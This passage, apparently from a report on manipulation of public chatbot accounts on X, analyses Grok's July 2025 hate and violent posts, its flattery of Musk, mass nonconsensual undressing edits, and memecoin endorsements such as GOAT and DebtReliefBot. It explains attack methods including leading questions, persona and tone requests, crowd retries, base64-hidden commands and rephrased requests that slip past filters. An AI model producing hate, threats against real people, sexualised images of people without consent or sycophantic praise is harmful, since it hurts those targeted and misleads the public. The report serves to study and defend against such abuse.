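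### Scanning the question and scanning the answer

Examining what users send to the chatbot would not stop these attacks. If X checked every mention of Grok for links, threats and suspicious instructions, the advert scheme would still get through, because "where is this video from?" contains nothing objectionable. A request to repeat a profile would also pass, since in both cases the harmful text is in another field. Scanning posts on X would not help against the shared conversations, because their victims find them through a search engine and never tag anyone.

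Scanning every field that goes into the context would be more thorough, and the BleepingComputer article lists it as a possible remedy. But the list of fields grows whenever the platform adds a feature, and the people who add a caption or a source label may not expect a chatbot to repeat it.

The finished reply is a single piece of text that must contain any words the attacker wants the public to see. In the advert scheme, a scan of the reply would have found a web address and could have compared it with lists of known malicious sites, but it would have missed new domains not yet listed. A traffic distribution system can also show a harmless page to a scanner and a different one to a person. X could avoid judging the destination by barring Grok from posting links beneath promoted videos, as it already does for the adverts themselves, though some honest answers would also lose their links.

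Some of the profile posts would have been easier to catch than others. Software can recognise a call to assassinate a named person fairly reliably, whoever first wrote it. The false accusation is harder to catch, because a reply that debunks a rumour contains many of the same words as a reply that spreads it. Grok's later statement that there was no evidence against Musk had to mention what he was accused of, so a scan that blocked every mention of the subject would also have blocked the correction.

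The chatbot company could also check a shared conversation when the user publishes it, looking for commands that download and run a program from an unknown address. Some legitimate installation guides contain commands of the same form, so the check would raise false alarms. The AMOS command also hid its address in base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, so a scanner would have to decode the string to find the link. Encoded text played a part in the wallet theft of May 2026 too. The attacker can delete the prompts that produced the command, but has to leave the command itself on the page for the victim to copy, so a scanner can still read it.

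## Provoking the account, alone and in crowds

An attacker can plant the exact words a chatbot posts, but people can also get it to write harmful words of its own by asking in the right way. The best-known early case, Microsoft's Tay, involved both. Microsoft released the chatbot with its own Twitter account in March 2016, and in less than 24 hours users had baited it into racist and antisemitic posts, including praise of Hitler. Microsoft took Tay down and apologised, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, an NPR report mostly about a later incident.

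Tay would repeat a sentence if a user told it to "repeat after me", and users dictated some of its most notorious posts this way. Those posts are not evidence for the common claim that Tay learned bigotry from its users. That claim may still be partly true, because Tay also wrote offensive replies that nobody had dictated. An operator can stop dictation by removing one feature, but it is much harder to fix a model that composes offensive posts itself in answer to ordinary-looking questions.

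### What one user can do

One method is a leading question, whose wording assumes part of the answer. If someone asks which historical figure would be best at dealing with a group of people, any direct answer accepts that the group is a problem. Users can also give the chatbot a persona, or write aggressively and wait for it to match their tone.

Migliarini and colleagues looked for the results of such requests in GrokSet, their dataset of Grok threads from March to October 2025. They ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on Grok's replies. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09% of the total, and three annotators then read them all. Of the flagged replies, 150 were obscene, 63 were insults, 36 were sexually explicit and the other 117 were more generally toxic.

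Grok was rarely toxic without encouragement. The flagged replies clustered around simple requests for a persona and tone matching. One user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words, and it did. Another swore at Grok and got an equally profane but factual explanation of why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water. Migliarini and colleagues think the model treats a style as a legitimate instruction and lets it override the rules about content.

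The annotators found no case of Grok complying with a plainly dangerous request, such as one for bomb-making instructions. When a user asked how an anime character would handle "jewish subversion", Grok wrote a cheerful answer about the character but said the phrase was a conspiracy theory that had no place in the story. It also tended to deflect people who were only trying to provoke it, usually by joking and changing the subject.

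Migliarini and colleagues call 0.09% a conservative lower bound because X may have removed the worst replies before they collected the data. In their table of categories, Detoxify found no threats or attacks on identity groups, even though the period includes 8 July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and described violence against a named person. X deleted many of those posts, and Detoxify may have missed some that survived, since a reply can recommend genocide without swearing. The figure is therefore a fair guide to how often Grok was crude on an ordinary day, but is of little use for judging its worst days.

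A count of requests is similarly low. Bobek and colleagues classified 0.4% of the mentions in their spring 2025 sample as harassment, which would be nearly 700. They probably classified some unkind requests as humour, a category that made up 9.9% of mentions and included requests to "roast" someone.

### What a crowd adds

Suppose Grok refuses a certain kind of request 99 times out of 100. One person who tries once has a 1% chance of success, but if 300 people each try once, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 95%. People will then share a successful attempt without the failed ones.

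The attempts also improve, because people can copy a request that worked, as they did with Remoteli.io's bot in 2022, and change only the target.

Hostile posts in a thread, including Grok's own earlier replies, become context for its next answer. If the operator has told the model to match the tone of the conversation, each successful provocation makes another more likely.

### Grok in July 2025

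On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the holiday weekend, xAI updated the system prompt, which it had been publishing since May. The new version told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided those claims were well substantiated.

The trouble became obvious on 8 July. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traces it to a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed by a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot owned an X account and said she was celebrating the deaths of white children. NPR found a TikTok video from 2021, four years before the flood, that seemed to be the source of the screenshot, and the woman in it appeared to have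 no connection with the account.

Grok then drew attention to the surname with the phrase "every damn time", which comes from an antisemitic meme. When users asked what it meant, Grok explained that the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and added several stereotypes. Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right social network Gab, posted that "incredible things are happening". Someone asked under that post which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." When asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

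Grok also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

Other users turned Grok against Will Stancil, a lawyer and political analyst in Minnesota who was already a frequent target of far-right accounts on X. By Stancil's count, hundreds of users asked Grok for violent fantasies, and it responded with graphic descriptions of rape and murder and with instructions for picking the lock on Stancil's front door. Less than a month earlier, a gunman had killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota legislator, at home. In the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025), Stancil told the columnist Jennifer Brooks that the people asking were more frightening than the chatbot. Stancil said they wanted to take it to new extremes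 and that the whole thing "had a mob atmosphere".

That Tuesday xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims. Grok stopped posting text, answered only with pictures for a while, and then stopped that too. xAI also began deleting posts, though Stancil had already taken screenshots.

### Users or the operator?

Musk blamed the users, at least in part. On 9 July he wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially."

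xAI gave a longer explanation a few days later. In an apology that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, it attributed the posts to an update containing "deprecated code", which had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", extremist ones included. xAI said it had found the cause through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduced the three instructions that it blamed. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

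This is much more specific than Musk's explanation and puts more of the responsibility on the operator. It also fits the experience of Stancil, who said that Grok used to refuse such prompts and publicly asked it why it had refused them two days earlier. Far-right users had been on X all along, but Grok's instructions had just changed. The comparison is imperfect because more people were probably trying by Tuesday, after seeing that such prompts worked. Still, The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reported that observers had found some antisemitic replies in threads with no clear prompting, which user manipulation would not explain.

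Grok named Hitler in answer to a heavily leading question, and hundreds of people specifically asked it to describe violence against Stancil. The update probably explains why Grok would write such things that week, but users largely determined what it wrote and about whom.

Parts of xAI's explanation are open to doubt. The line it removed on Tuesday, which journalists had focused on, is not one of the three it blamed. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they had empirical support. That would make sense if xAI's ablations had shown that the line was not at fault, but xAI did not publish the results, and outsiders have no access to the code it called deprecated. xAI had also disowned changes to Grok's instructions in February and May of that year, so this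 was its third such explanation in five months.

The new prompt also told Grok not to engage directly with users who seemed to be manipulating or provoking it. That may help with an obvious troll, but Grok has to recognise the manipulation, and a well-chosen leading question can look like curiosity.

### The flattery of Musk

In November 2025, X users noticed that Grok ranked Musk above almost anyone at almost anything. It placed him "among the top 10 minds in history" and rated him above the basketball player LeBron James in "holistic fitness". People then began asking how Musk would compare with famous figures in obscene or absurd pursuits, and Grok kept praising him. It wrote, for instance, that he would have "built a more resilient Soviet state faster". The posts later disappeared. Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about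 me".

PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* mocked this explanation and called it extremely likely that Musk had taken steps to make Grok more complimentary. The article offers no direct evidence of such a change, but the order of events counts against Musk's account. Users asked the obscene questions after people had noticed the flattery, as a way of making fun of it. Whatever sport or vice they asked about, Grok reliably named Musk the winner.

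A fairly simple experiment, asking the same leading questions about other people, could have separated the two explanations. If leading questions were enough, Grok should have flattered those people just as absurdly. If it did so only for Musk, the cause would more likely be in the system prompt, the training, or the posts it found when searching X. PC Gamer does not report such a comparison.

Operators can easily blame "adversarial prompting" for a bad post, because nearly everything a public chatbot account posts is something a user asked for. The label is most informative when the operator can also show that the account behaved normally until people used an unusual technique. In November, people had asked the account who was better, which is an ordinary question.

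### The requests to undress people

The largest case of mass prompting involved edited photographs. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos* reports that Grok drew criticism in May 2025 for editing photographs in response to requests such as "remove her clothes", and then began to refuse. On 29 December X introduced a feature for altering real photographs. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) describes how a joke about putting famous people in bikinis spread to people who weren't famous, and how some users uploaded photographs from elsewhere just so that Grok could alter them.

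Musk made the joke much more visible on 31 December, when he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) compared the nine days from that date with the nine days before. The number of images Grok posted rose from 311,762 to more than 4.4 million.

The requests often appeared directly under the victim's own post. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's (2026) report for the research group AI Forensics, covers 50,000 mentions of Grok collected from 25 December to 1 January. In 97.5% of the mentions that were replies, someone other than the original poster had tagged Grok. At least a quarter of all mentions were requests for an image. Some of the victims were teenagers who had posted a picture of themselves with a harmless request, and men in the replies then asked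 for degrading or sexual versions. Grok complied in every example Bouchaud lists.

Estimates of the volume vary widely, partly because they measure different things. On 31 December the AI detection company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed. The company called this figure conservative, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Reuters counted requests and found 102 attempts to undress women in ten minutes at a busy time, according to the newsletter Deepfake Watch. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed Grok's posts over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

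The two largest estimates cover more than a week. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the other estimate, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research group that Musk had sued in 2023. The CCDH classified 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712 of the 4.6 million total.

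Dividing each estimate by the length of its period makes them easier to compare.

| Source of estimate | Period | What it counted | Approximate number per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualised images in the stream it observed | 60 |
| Reuters | Ten minutes at peak use | Attempts to undress women | 610 |
| Oh | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 |
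| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 11,400 |

The first two figures come from narrow observations and aren't estimates of everything Grok posted. The other three are reasonably close, given their different methods. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and its definition included people in underwear or swimwear. Bouchaud's sample offers a rough check on the New York Times figure of 41%. In that sample, 53% of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those were of women, so about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing. However, the samples cover different days, and "minimal clothing" isn't the same as "sexualised".

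CCDH's sample had 20,000 images, so chance could have moved its 65% figure by less than one percentage point, far less than the choice of definition could. Chance has a larger effect on CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 images of children, which it based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

None of the totals in the millions counts victims or nonconsensual images. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs, the prompts or whether the person had agreed. Some users asked for pictures of themselves, and several requests could concern the same photograph. But if only a tenth of the images in the New York Times estimate were nonconsensual, that would still be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums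 for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

### How X restricted the feature, and what continued

X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), while governments in several countries were investigating. On 14 January it added technical restrictions to stop the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users in every country, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. It also banned generating images of real people in such clothing, but only where those images were illegal.

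Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions on the account also did not apply to Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

The public requests continued on a smaller scale. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and analysed 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 where a user seemed to have requested sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The rate was 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

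That 3% and CCDH's 65% are not comparable enough to credit X with a reduction of more than nine tenths. Fontana and colleagues warn that they have no comparable data from before the restrictions, and their definition was stricter, since it required an explicit request as well as a sexualised result. Yet the number of images seems to have fallen too. Only about 2.5% of the conversations they collected contained an image by Grok, whereas at least a quarter of mentions in Bouchaud's sample had asked for one. Not every request produces an image, but the gap is large. The public abuse had probably declined a great deal by February, though these studies don't show by how much.

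Users may have adapted their requests to the rules. Swimwear, the subject of the original joke, came up in only 5.2% of the confirmed cases, while 60.4% involved making clothing more revealing. Users asked Grok to open a button, shorten a hem or change a fabric, or gave it a picture of a costume to put on somebody else. Three quarters of the cases combined at least two types of change. A filter that looks for words such as "bikini" or "nude" would miss many of these requests, such as one to make a dress red and transparent.

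In 85.9% of the conversations, the target was one person, and 80.9% of the targets appeared to be women or girls. The model classified 22.7% of the targets as private individuals, but it agreed with the human annotators on people's public roles only 52% of the time, so that share is very uncertain.

By this stage a small group was responsible for much of the abuse. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. The 170 users who made more than one such request accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active made a fifth of the requests. The sample captured only some of Grok's conversations, so these people had probably made many more requests than the researchers saw. If X's restriction to paying users still applied, X also held their payment details.

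### Organised campaigns and imitation

*Coordinated prompting* means many users or accounts pressing a chatbot towards the same output. It can be organised, with people agreeing on a target in advance or one person controlling many accounts, or it can spread by imitation, as people see a result they like and try it themselves. The two can look identical in a thread. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), a study of how posts spread, similarly distinguishes deliberate coordination from users independently converging on the same behaviour.

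The undressing requests look mostly like imitation. They rose steeply after Musk's post, and the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 different users. Telegram users exchanged tips on making such images, which shows a little organisation but not a directed campaign. Stancil's description of a feeding frenzy also suggests that people encouraged one another in public. Some users may have planned their requests in private, which would not be visible in the public posts.

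The best documented case of accounts apparently working together to prompt Grok is the advert scheme of September 2025. It involved hundreds of accounts, which posted so constantly that they were probably automated. The fraudsters wanted Grok to post a link, though, and there is less evidence of accounts working together to make it post abuse or political statements.

X has enough automated accounts for such a campaign. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language activity in Japanese-language X, identified 734,173 coordinated accounts. Political claims made up only 0.038% of their posts, most of the reactions they received came from inside the network, and X had suspended 96.79% of them by the time the researchers checked. The study wasn't about Grok, but accounts that get little attention from real people could still be used to prompt a chatbot, which will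 often answer a mention from an account with no followers.

On the whole, the accounts that tag Grok don't look like throwaway bots. Mei and colleagues found that more than 75% of the accounts in their late-2025 sample had posted at least 1,000 times, and more than 75% were at least 1.6 years old. This evidence is indirect, and it is biased towards genuine users because the researchers could not retrieve the profiles of accounts that X had already suspended. Attackers can also buy or steal old accounts, and a campaign of a few hundred bots would hardly affect these figures in a week with seven million mentions.

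More capable automation is possible. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all played by language models. When DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, played the fraudsters, they cheated 41% of the ordinary users. Letting the fraudsters share information privately made the fraud significantly worse. The experiment did not include a public chatbot account, but agents that can divide up the work of deceiving people could presumably also take turns rephrasing a question to Grok.

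Researchers couldn't tell a coordinated campaign from a trend by the wording of the prompts alone, because imitators copy the wording too. A stronger sign of a campaign would be the same set of accounts tagging Grok within minutes of one another in several unrelated threads. Samples of a few hundred conversations a day, like the one Mei and colleagues collected, would usually include only one or two of these accounts. X has the complete record of mentions and login data that could show whether one person controls the accounts.

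## Getting the account to name or endorse a crypto token

People also press chatbot accounts for remarks that could raise the price of something they own, usually a *token*, which is a crypto asset that anyone can create in minutes and offer for trade. A single name can be enough, and the remark does not have to be false or offensive.

### Why a remark can move a price

Creating a token costs almost nothing, so new tokens are plentiful and their creators struggle to get attention. Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, recorded 200,443 launches in 88.3 hours in late September 2026, or about 2,270 an hour, on pump.fun, a site for creating tokens on the Solana blockchain. Of the launches with complete records, 53% never held more than 1 SOL (Solana's currency) of buyers' money.

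Attention matters so much because most of these tokens are *memecoins*, which refer to a joke or a trend and earn no income. Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, note that a memecoin's value depends entirely on perceived interest. According to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), a memecoin's success typically depends on its "lore", the story people tell about it online. A post by a famous chatbot can supply both the interest and the story.

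Early holders profit if other people buy after them. A new pump.fun token trades against a *bonding curve*, a formula that sets the price from the amounts of SOL and tokens in a pool. The product of the two amounts stays constant, so every purchase raises the price for the next buyer.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the formula starts from 30 SOL and 1,000 million tokens, and that there are no fees. The initial 30 SOL is only an accounting figure, which nobody can withdraw. An early buyer pays 1 SOL and gets about 32.3 million tokens. Then a chatbot mentions the token, and other people pay in 29 SOL. The early buyer can now sell for 3.64 SOL, a profit of 2.64 SOL. That leaves 26.36 SOL for the later buyers, so if they all sell, they lose 2.64 SOL between them, all of which went to the early buyer as profit.

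The same example shows why reports of a token's market value can mislead. Market value, or market capitalisation, is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. Just before the early buyer sells, the market value is 120 SOL, although buyers have paid in only 30. Likewise, buyers have not paid $1 billion into a token "worth" $1 billion, and its holders could not all sell at the latest price.

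In Gafarov's data, late buyers lost money overall. Gafarov also simulated an outsider who bought at the earliest sign that a coordinated group of wallets was buying. The outsider lost money in all 32 versions of the simulation and did no better than someone who bought at random. This outsider reacted to patterns of purchases, not to chatbot posts, but a person who buys after reading a post probably has the same problem, because faster traders have already bought.

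A well-known name can attract buyers even if the chatbot posts nothing. When Musk announced Grok in November 2023, the price of an existing token called XAI immediately rose, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) in Fortune. CoinDesk's *GROK Dumps 50% as Links to Failed Projects Halts AI-Inspired Token's Rally* (2023) describes another token, GROK, which had no connection with the chatbot. The token gained about 13,000% in nine days and reached a market value of $150 million, then lost nearly $100 million of that value within a day after people linked its developer to earlier failed projects.

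### Truth Terminal and GOAT

The best-known endorsement by a chatbot came from Truth Terminal, an AI account on X. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist in New Zealand, started the account in June 2024. He had trained its model, a version of Meta's Llama, on transcripts of conversations involving another chatbot. The account often posted about a mock religion based on Goatse, an obscene image from the early internet. Unlike Grok, it could not post without a person's approval. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025), a BBC article, explains that Ayrey looked through the model's possible replies and chose among them. The account became better known in July 2024, when the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin.

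On 10 October, Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus and promised to keep writing about it "until I manifest it into existence". Someone else then spent less than $2 to create a token with that name, GOAT, on pump.fun. Several users replied to the bot with the token's address and the words "Manifestation complete". CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024) reports that people who held GOAT kept tagging the bot until it started discussing the token. The Defiant also reported that traders who had bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it to draw attention to their investment.

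The bot read its feed on X before writing, so these posts could influence it as part of its context, without any training on them. CoinDesk wrote that the bot absorbed the posts into its training data, but that is unlikely to have happened within hours.

Ayrey also had a direct part in the endorsement. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of the events, Ayrey publicly asked the bot at 1:16 a.m. on 11 October whether it endorsed the token and would buy any. Twelve minutes later the bot confirmed that it endorsed GOAT. Ayrey told Walker that the bot was asked several times, and that essentially every possible answer contained an endorsement, before Ayrey approved the post. The Information reported that the bot promoted the token without prompting from Ayrey, but Ayrey's account and the public question contradict this.

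By 14 October, GOAT's market value had risen from $5,000 to $150 million in less than 72 hours, according to Cointelegraph's *An AI bot didn’t create the GOAT crypto token* (2024). It peaked in November, according to Fortune (2024), and had fallen by more than half before Christmas.

| Date | Market value of GOAT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 10 October 2024 | $4,000 to $5,000 | The Defiant, Cointelegraph |
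| Before the endorsement, 11 October | $1.8 million | CoinDesk |
| 14 October | $150 million | Cointelegraph |
| 16 October | $300 million | CoinDesk |
| Peak, November | $1.3 billion | Fortune |
| 19 December | $510 million | Fortune |
| October 2025 | about $80 million | Walker |

GOAT rose about 400-fold before the endorsement and about 170-fold in the five days after it. Some of the first buyers were probably betting that the bot would endorse the token, so it is hard to separate the effect of the post from the effect of buyers expecting it.

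Early GOAT holders who sold in time made money. Ayrey bought some, received more as gifts and claimed to keep the holding deliberately low. People also sent tokens to the bot's own wallet, which held more than $500,000 within about a week, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. Walker gives two figures for the wallet's peak in 2025, about $50 million and $66 million. By 16 October, backers of other memecoins had sent the bot hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens, hoping it would promote their coins too.

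Anyone who bought GOAT at its peak and held it until October 2025 lost about 94%. Nobody seems to have published a full record of who bought at what price, so the total losses are unknown.

### The hacked account

On 29 October 2024, attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote their own memecoin. They had used fake documents to impersonate him to the company that managed his website's domain. Recovering the account took three days. Some people suspected Ayrey of staging the hack, but a well-known blockchain investigator published a report that supported Ayrey's story and linked the attack to a larger hacking operation.

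Truth Terminal's account and wallets were unaffected. The attackers had taken over the account of a person whom GOAT traders followed closely and could post whatever they liked, so they did not need to persuade a model to write anything. The posts are therefore not evidence of what people can get a chatbot to endorse.

### DebtReliefBot

On 7 March 2025, the day Grok began answering mentions on X, a user called domin asked it to suggest a name and ticker (the short code traders use) for a token that Bankrbot could create. Bankrbot, a downstream bot run by a company called Bankr, creates and trades tokens for people who tag it on X. Grok proposed "DebtReliefBot" and "DRB", which it called "short, memorable". Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as a request and used a service called Clanker to launch the token on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum.

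According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), Bankr automatically created a wallet for any X account that interacted with its bot, including Grok's, and linked it to that account's login. At the time, an account also had to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens before it could launch one. Grok's wallet didn't have enough, so someone from Bankr's community sent them. The launch therefore needed one person to ask for a name and another to provide the tokens.

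xAI apparently had no part in this. In BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder, who goes by "Deployer", said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account was the only means of controlling it. The article is about a theft of DRB from the same wallet in May 2026.

*The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that DRB reached a market value of about $38 million within three days. Other users asked Grok for more names, and Bankrbot launched 16 more tokens from its replies, making 17 in all. Later on 7 March, a user got Grok to send about 4 ETH (Ethereum's currency) from the trading fees its wallet had collected.

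Bankr responded by making its bot ignore Grok. Deployer told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". The change protected the money in the wallet, but it also stopped people from launching more tokens through Grok, which Peaster thinks secured DRB's position as the main unofficial Grok token. If Bankr acted as quickly as Peaster suggests, much of DRB's rise came after the change. Buyers who wanted a token that Grok had named then had only 17 to choose from, and DRB was the first.

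Few people see a typical Grok reply, so the one naming DRB probably needed help to reach so many buyers. Some of that help came from companies with an interest in the trading. On 10 March the Base team posted that Grok had "launched a token on Base" and was collecting fees, presenting this as an example of AI "making markets". Bankr's founder also publicised Grok's earnings and noted that anyone could now launch a token on X for free.

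### How much trading the fees imply

ForkLog reported that Deployer put Grok's earnings at $270,000 in the first three days. These were creator fees, a share of every trade that Clanker automatically paid to the wallet it had recorded as the token's creator.

The terms at the time were a fee of 1% on each trade, of which the creator received 40%. The Block's *Clanker team earns $13 million in revenue from over 200,000 tokens* (2025) confirms the 1% and says that Clanker shared it with the creator and with the service through which the person had launched the token, such as Bankr. The 40% is consistent with a later notice from Farcaster, the social network where Clanker began, which says that Clanker's older versions charged up to 0.6%. That leaves 0.4% of each trade for the creator. The implied volume of trading is therefore:

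$270,000 ÷ (0.01 × 0.40) = $67.5 million

The Block's earlier article describes the creator's fees differently, as "0.25% of swap fees". Read literally, 0.25% of the 1% fee would imply $10.8 billion of trading in three days, which is implausible for a token that peaked at $38 million. If the article meant 0.25% of each trade, the total would be $108 million. The lower estimate averages $22.5 million a day, close to the $25 million that Peaster reported for a single day about a week after the launch, but DRB's volume probably varied too much for this to show which estimate is right.

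Even with the right percentage, $67.5 million is approximate. Grok's wallet could earn fees from all 17 tokens, and Clanker paid those fees partly in the tokens themselves. If DRB's price rose after the wallet received its share, the $270,000 includes that gain and the true volume was lower than $67.5 million.

Volume also counts the same money each time it changes hands, so it doesn't show how much people invested. The fees are a better measure of what trading cost them. Traders would have paid $675,000 in fees on $67.5 million of trades, of which about $405,000 went to Clanker and Bankr. Bankr stopped launching tokens for Grok even though these fees gave it a financial reason to continue.

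The reward for creators is now much larger. Bankr's help pages describe a 1.2% fee, 95% of which goes to the creator. On those terms, the same $67.5 million of trading would pay the creator about $770,000.

### Whether this was manipulation

Asking a chatbot to name a token is not an attack. Domin asked openly, Grok gave a harmless answer, and the name implied nothing about the token's value. Many buyers must have known they were betting on a joke, since DRB's only appeal was the story of how Grok had named it. The OECD runs a monitor that classifies news about AI. Its entry *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) cites no evidence of harm and does not class the launches as an incident.

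The title of that entry overstates Grok's role, though, and the monitor judged the case from an article that was mainly about AI autonomy, not about what happened to buyers. On 19 May 2026, FXEmpire's *DebtReliefBot (DRB) Profile & Statistics* showed a market value of about $6.1 million, and anyone who had bought at the peak and held on was down 84%. A loss alone doesn't prove that someone deceived the buyers, because people can lose money on a joke they understand. But some buyers may have thought that xAI or Musk was behind the token, and there seems to be no survey of DRB buyers that could show how many.

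The Block reports that the users who asked for the other 16 names hoped to profit from the "Grok brand". A name Grok suggested can look like an endorsement once someone sells a token under it.

A contract address is more useful to a promoter than a name. Anyone can create another token with the same name, and Base's documentation warns that different launches can share a ticker, so buyers need the address to find the right one. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that in March 2025, Grok gave out the address of a token it called GrokCoin after a series of leading questions about what it would call its own memecoin. A reader who saw only the final answer could have taken it for an official announcement.

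GOAT is closer to manipulation than DRB, because people who already owned the token pressed the account to promote it. But they did so in public, and the person who ran the account put the question to it and approved the answer. In a *pump and dump*, promoters raise a price with misleading statements and then sell to the people they have drawn in. Nobody appears to have shown that GOAT's early holders planned together to do this, and Gafarov warns that blockchain records alone cannot establish intent.

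### Evidence about the effect on prices

Token prices have risen sharply after chatbot posts, but there seems to be no study that measures how much of the rise the posts cause. The reconstruction of the Truth Terminal story cites a second example, from 21 October 2024, when the bot briefly endorsed a token called RUSSELL and the token's price rose 30% within hours. It is hard to tell how much the endorsement contributed without knowing how often similar tokens rose that much on an ordinary day.

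A rising price may not reflect real buyers. Mongardini and Mei examined 707 memecoins that had more than doubled in price over three months, and found signs of artificial growth in 82.6% of them. The signs included *wash trading*, in which someone trades with themselves to make a token look popular, and small purchases timed to move the price sharply in a thinly traded market. Someone who gets a chatbot to mention a token could use these methods at the same time, making it look as if the post had caused the rise.

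The closest research concerns posts by a person. *The Credibility Cryptocurrency Valuation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is an event study of Musk's tweets about Dogecoin, the oldest well-known memecoin. It estimates how the price would have moved without the tweets and compares that with what happened. The researchers found the abnormal rise hard to explain by anything other than Musk's influence. They also wanted to know whether the effect would fade as he kept posting. Musk's tweets reach far more people than a typical reply by Grok, so we can't infer much about chatbots from the size of the effect, but the question about repetition applies to them too.

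The 17 tokens launched through Grok are weak evidence that a mention by the account isn't enough to make a token valuable. The same account named all of them and the same bot launched them, but only DRB became famous. DRB was the first, and the others could only copy its story. The unrelated GROK token of 2023 had reached about four times DRB's peak value without any mention by the chatbot.

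## When another program treats a reply as a command

Everyone who bought DRB because Grok had named it made their own decision to buy. When a downstream bot acts directly on Grok's post, no person has to make that decision.

Bankrbot shows how this is meant to work. Suppose Alice tags it on X and asks it to send ten tokens to Bob. It looks up the wallet linked to Alice's X login and sends the tokens from there. Alice doesn't need to handle a *private key*, the secret number that signs a wallet's transactions, because her X account takes its place. This is reasonably safe as long as only she can post from her account, since a thief would have to take over the account to steal her tokens.

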